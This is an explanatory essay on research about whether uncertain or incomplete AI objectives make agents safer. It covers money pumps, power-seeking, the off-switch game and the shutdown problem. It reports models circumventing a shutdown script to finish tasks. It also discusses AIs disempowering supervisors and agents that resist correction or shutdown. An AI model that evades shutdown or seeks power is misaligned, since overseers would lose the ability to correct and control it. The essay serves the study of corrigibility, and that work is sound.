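*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for an AI to hold back. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes will bring about catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over, but a superintelligent robot maximizing the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world. They also showed that the right limit on capability, between these extremes, both averts catastrophe and gives valuable results. This supports Eckersley's distrust of fixed objectives, but for a different reason from his,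 because the problem would arise even if ethics had a single complete ranking, as long as nobody could write it down accurately.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a more exact counterpart to Eckersley's suggestion that an uncertain agent should ask for help. True rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to the loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a set threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor. They also proved that, when acting on its own, the agent will not bring about any event simple enough for a short program to recognize unless a mentor has done so before. The agent has a single reward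 throughout, and its caution requires uncertainty only about what will happen, not about what is good.

### The money-pump objection

All these rules face an objection from decision theory. An agent that leaves options unranked may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent has a successful writing career and is offered a career in medicine instead. It may accept, since it ranks neither above the other. It may then trade medicine for a slightly less successful writing career, for the same reason. It now has a worse version of the career it started with, even though it knew both offers in advance. An agent that tossed a coin at each offer would end up with the worse career a quarter of the time.

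In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Some AI safety researchers predicted from such arguments that advanced systems will avoid exploitation and so end up behaving as if they maximize a utility function. If so, competent agents would not keep the gaps in their preferences that Eckersley wanted.

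Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that the agent need not make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the successful writing career, it will refuse the less successful one and remain a doctor. He argued that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules out Y and the agent must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

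Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into a formal rule for choosing between plans. He proved that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about events. Eckersley's sampling rule lacks this guarantee if the agent applies it afresh to each decision. To get it, the agent would have to remember the options it has turned down, or sample whole plans.

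Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, questioned the prediction for a different reason. He suspected that the money pump argument for completeness works for modelling an AI's behaviour, but he doubted that full immunity to exploitation is worth the effort. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it and can use it, and swindlers have easier methods, such as lying. Making a system's preferences perfectly consistent also takes computation and effort that its developers could put into other abilities.

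Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that the gaps in an agent's preferences would close anyway. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up that veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both want. Wherever the contract removes the vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking of the three toppings. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a single agent with incomplete preferences has the same incentive to complete them.

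In the comments, Thornley answered that the incentive comes from the veto rule, which ignores future offers. A pair that looked ahead would accept anchovy so it could trade it for pepperoni, and would not need a contract. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can plan with probabilities. He conceded, though, that such an agent might still be indifferent to completing its preferences, and he had not found a way to prevent this.

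Completion has limits under Petersen's rule. The rule never makes the agent rank options it previously found incomparable unless new options appear, and even then some choices remain arbitrary. His example is a mule that cannot compare hay with water and picks the hay at random. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred the hay all along.

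A commenter on his post thought that this missed the point, because the agent would choose one acceptable plan at the outset and then behave just as if it had complete preferences, even when someone tried to make it change course. This objection is the important one for Eckersley's purposes, because he wanted uncertainty to affect how a powerful system treats people while it acts. An agent that resolves its uncertainty with a single random draw and then pursues the result without hesitation may avoid every money pump but still lack the restraint he hoped for.

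## Did other researchers accept that uncertain objectives make AI safer?

Eckersley ended his paper by claiming that an AI that is unsure what is good will be less inclined to take power away from people. This claim goes well beyond population ethics, and it seems to have received little direct support, although other researchers have cited his point that human values leave some comparisons open. Later work does describe agents that have a reason to accept correction, or at least no reason to resist it, but their good behaviour depends on something more specific than uncertainty about ethics.

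### Two conjectures about certainty and power

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as resources and control. An AI built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess could both use more computers, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Eckersley stressed that some people, companies, governments or other AIs will probably work against whatever an AI is trying to achieve, so the AI may have reason to take away their ability to do so.

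He believed that this danger was closely tied to moral certainty, and he offered two conjectures. The totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents whose objective functions are "mathematically certain, monotonically increasing, open-ended" will form subgoals "to disable or dis-empower other agents in all or almost all cases". Under such a function, more of whatever it measures is always better, and the task is never finished. The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not form such subgoals against other agents "unless those agents constitute a probable threat to a wide range of ...".

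He proved neither. He called the second the converse of the first, and a converse always needs its own argument.

Eckersley qualified the first conjecture in two footnotes. One explains that "almost all" excludes objectives intricately tuned to preserve all other agents, though he was unsure whether anyone could define or achieve such tuning. The other explains the restriction to open-ended goals. Nick Bostrom had argued that limited goals are dangerous too, because an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop checking that it had counted correctly. Eckersley thought designers could probably avoid this by rounding the AI's estimate of its chance of success, or by slightly penalizing further actions.

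Eckersley based his case for a link between certainty and power partly on politics. He wrote that totalitarianism has often rested on supposed moral certainty, and cited Simone de Beauvoir's *The Ethics of Ambiguity* among other works. The comparison is suggestive, but some people have been certain that everyone has a right to liberty, and some rulers with few moral convictions have seized power.

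### Being unsure of the goal but sure of the means

The second conjecture faces a problem when the same means would serve every objective an agent considers possible. Suppose an AI is unsure whether to pursue total welfare, average welfare or scientific knowledge, and taking over a country's power stations would let it achieve more of any of the three, even after counting the harm to the owners. A partial order built from the three objectives ranks the takeover above restraint because it is better by all three. An uncertain ordering gives the takeover a 100% probability of being better, so under either approach the AI's doubts about ethics don't affect its decision.

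Uncertainty can even strengthen an agent's motive to acquire resources, because an agent that has not settled on a goal has more use for resources that would serve any goal it might adopt. Eckersley suggested that a very capable agent could do research to break ties, which would itself take computing power.

The result changes if one of the possible objectives gives great weight to people's control over their own lives. A partial order then leaves the takeover and restraint unranked, so the outcome depends on the decision rule. An agent that asks for supervision when options are unranked will hold back, but one that chooses at random may not. With an uncertain ordering, if the takeover has a 70% chance of being better, the AI goes ahead under Eckersley's margin rule with a margin of 20 percentage points. Under his sampling rule, it goes ahead 70% of the time. Occasional restraint then gives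 little protection against an act that is hard to reverse, because if the AI draws again at each opportunity, there is a 97% chance that it will have taken over by the third.

Any restraint in this example comes from an objective that values other people's freedom, and an agent certain of that objective would show more restraint. Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about self-preservation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals, but that does not mean an agent with several goals will resist being switched off, because another goal, such as respecting human preferences, may count against resisting. If so, the content and weight of an agent's goals matter more than its confidence in them, and "all or almost all cases" is too strong without some assumption about which goals AI systems will have.

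Eckersley's exception for threatening agents is also a large concession, because it could cover an AI's own supervisors. Read narrowly, it applies only to those who endanger many good things at once, such as a group preparing to release an engineered virus, and few people would object to disabling them. But anyone who can switch off or retrain an AI threatens whatever that AI is trying to do. A very capable AI may correctly believe that its work matters greatly to welfare, knowledge and freedom, which would make its supervisors a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. The exception therefore covers more people as the agent becomes more powerful, and the conjecture is specifically about powerful agents.

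### How the paper was received

Early reactions were friendly and brief. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, summarized the paper in early 2019 for issue 45 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, edited by Rohin Shah, who had suggested a proof strategy to Eckersley. Ngo took the underlying argument to be that aligning AGI will be hard partly because ethics is hard, and he agreed that uncertain objective functions might help with that. He was not convinced that framing the issue in terms of impossibility theorems and narrow AI was useful, and he wanted a philosophically clearer account. His summary mentioned the supposed link between moral certainty and instrumental subgoals, but he did not assess it.

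Carla Gomes, who studies dams in the Amazon basin, told MIT Technology Review that Eckersley's approach was "making an important step in the right direction", but warned that solving the whole problem would take a body of research. She was talking about systems that, like hers, have to weigh conflicting goals, and her remark isn't evidence of whether a powerful AI would tolerate opposition.

The same article quoted Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who expected people to hand over some control to machines because no single person can understand systems as complex as the stock market. He later co-wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of what AI cannot do. It lists "Impossibility theorems in AI alignment", apparently a reference to Eckersley's paper, directly below the theorems from population ethics. The survey marks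 both entries as proven and classes both as trade-offs, in which nobody can have everything at once. Its table also includes unproven claims, such as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The table has no entry for either of Eckersley's conjectures.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest use of Eckersley's ideas. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they criticize the common assumption that an AI should maximize the satisfaction of human preferences. They cite Eckersley for the point that a utility function leaves no room for values that people cannot weigh against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

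Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for building AI systems with incomplete preferences, faithfulness and safety, and they credit Eckersley only with the first. Faithfulness matters because a system that ranks every career or form of society might steer people towards the option it ranks highest before they have formed a preference of their own. For safety, they rely on other research. Alexander Turner and colleagues had shown that maximizing a wide range of utility functions leads agents to seek power, and Nate Soares and colleagues had shown that such agents avoid being shut down. These results are about agents that maximize, and they do not imply that an agent unsure of its objective will leave others alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues even suggest that uncertainty about which utility function to maximize might make an agent with complete preferences safe.

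### Deferring to someone who knows better

That last suggestion comes from research on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. In 2017, before Eckersley's paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published "The Off-Switch Game." In the game, a robot can take a proposed action, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are.

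Say the action is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and doing nothing is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act without asking | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 10, 40% chance of −10 | 2 | 6 | 5.90 |
| 99.9% chance of 10, 0.1% chance of −10 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.89 |

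In the first row, the robot triples the expected value by deferring, because the human will prevent the bad outcome. In the second row, the robot has almost nothing left to learn, so deferring to a human who never errs raises the expected value by only 0.01. If the human errs even 1% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. A small penalty for asking would have the same effect.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved these results again for a robot that infers a human's preferences from her choices. If the human sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never gains by deferring. If asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty always avoids supervision, even when the human is perfectly rational. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference in these cases but not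 sufficient, since a slightly unsure robot may still do better by acting. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

The off-switch game comes closest to proving Eckersley's hope that uncertain objectives make AI safer, and Hadfield-Menell was among the people he thanked for comments. But the robot in the game has the kind of objective Eckersley wanted to avoid, because it gives each option a single number and picks the option with the highest. It defers because the human has information it lacks, and it would gain nothing by deferring to someone equally torn between total and average welfare.

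The guarantee also fails if the robot has information that the human lacks. Suppose the robot can see that an action is worth 10, but the human, who sees less, expects it to be worth −1 and would stop it. The robot would get 0 by deferring, so it acts without deferring. Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the human has limited information, and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences between the robot's and the human's beliefs undermine their own guarantee too, and leave the problem to future work. They also call it an open question whether an AI would keep updating its beliefs as the theory assumes.

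Their result on incomplete preferences is closer to Eckersley's interests, though they do not cite him. Suppose a human has two goals and has to choose between options that she cannot compare. She may weigh the goals slightly differently on different days and so reverse her choice. To the robot she looks like someone who makes mistakes, so a robot that is certain about what she wants will never defer to her. If she can say that the options are incomparable, and the robot scores each option separately on her two goals, then no option is better than deferring to her by the standard the robot uses to compare pairs of scores. This is weaker than showing that the robot will defer, because the same may be true of other options.

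### Having no preference about being shut down

Elliott Thornley, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, instead proposed gaps in an agent's preferences about its own shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), he proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed. An agent with no preference either way has neither motive.

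He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent would rather earn $2 million than $1 million before being shut down in year five. It has no preference between either of these and earning $10 million before being shut down in year ten, so it has no reason to spend money on delaying its shutdown from year five to year ten.

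These gaps depend on how long the trajectories are, not on moral conflict. Ten years of work that cures a disease may be better than one year that achieves nothing, but the agent must not rank them. Among trajectories of equal length, Thornley's agent may have the kind of complete ranking Eckersley objected to, even when comparing small happy populations with huge, barely happy ones. Conversely, an agent torn between total and average welfare may resist shutdown if a longer life would let it increase both. Thornley's agent could still take other people's resources if that would earn it more in the time it has, but the benefit of the proposal is that people could then switch it off.

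Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the idea to AI assistants that handle many kinds of request. An assistant that adds up its rewards across all requests has an incentive to steer users towards easy ones. They suggest making trajectories incomparable if they differ in what the user requests or when. The assistant would then handle each request as well as it could without trying to influence which requests it gets. They add that incompleteness may not be necessary if AI systems remain limited tools, and that it is unclear how to engineer it at scale.

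Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way can collect far fewer coins than ordinary ones. The training rewards an agent for making short and long games equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever it gets. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100 coins, while a perfectly trained one averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax" and points out that it has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness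 in the everyday sense.

Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem by ranking instead. Their agent puts obeying the human's instruction about shutdown first and uses its task only to choose between options that obey equally well. A large enough bonus for obedience would have the same effect if the number of tasks were limited. If each task is worth 10, a bonus of 50 outweighs three tasks but not six, so an agent with an unlimited number of tasks needs strict priority. This is the "non-Archimedean" utility in the title, meaning that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of the other. The ranking is also a total order unless designers combine it with incomplete preferences, which they say is possible. On shutdown, where safety matters most, their agent is completely certain about what comes first, which is hard to reconcile with Eckersley's idea that certainty is the source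 of the danger.

Thorstad, who also does not cite Eckersley, doubts that the shutdown problem supports fears of an existential catastrophe. In one widely discussed experiment, three of thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) got around a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a list of maths problems. Clearer instructions sharply reduced this behaviour, and when Google DeepMind researchers explained exactly how to comply, it disappeared in the three models they tested. Thorstad adds that nothing catastrophic was at stake in the experiment.

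Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change what an AI prefers, or at least serve as a warning that carrying on may end badly, which is why the robot in the off-switch game defers. This reply works for an AI that already cares what people want or trusts their warnings. Thorstad argues that those who fear a catastrophe must show that future systems will lack both traits. However, a developer who wants assurance would have to show that a particular system has at least one of them.
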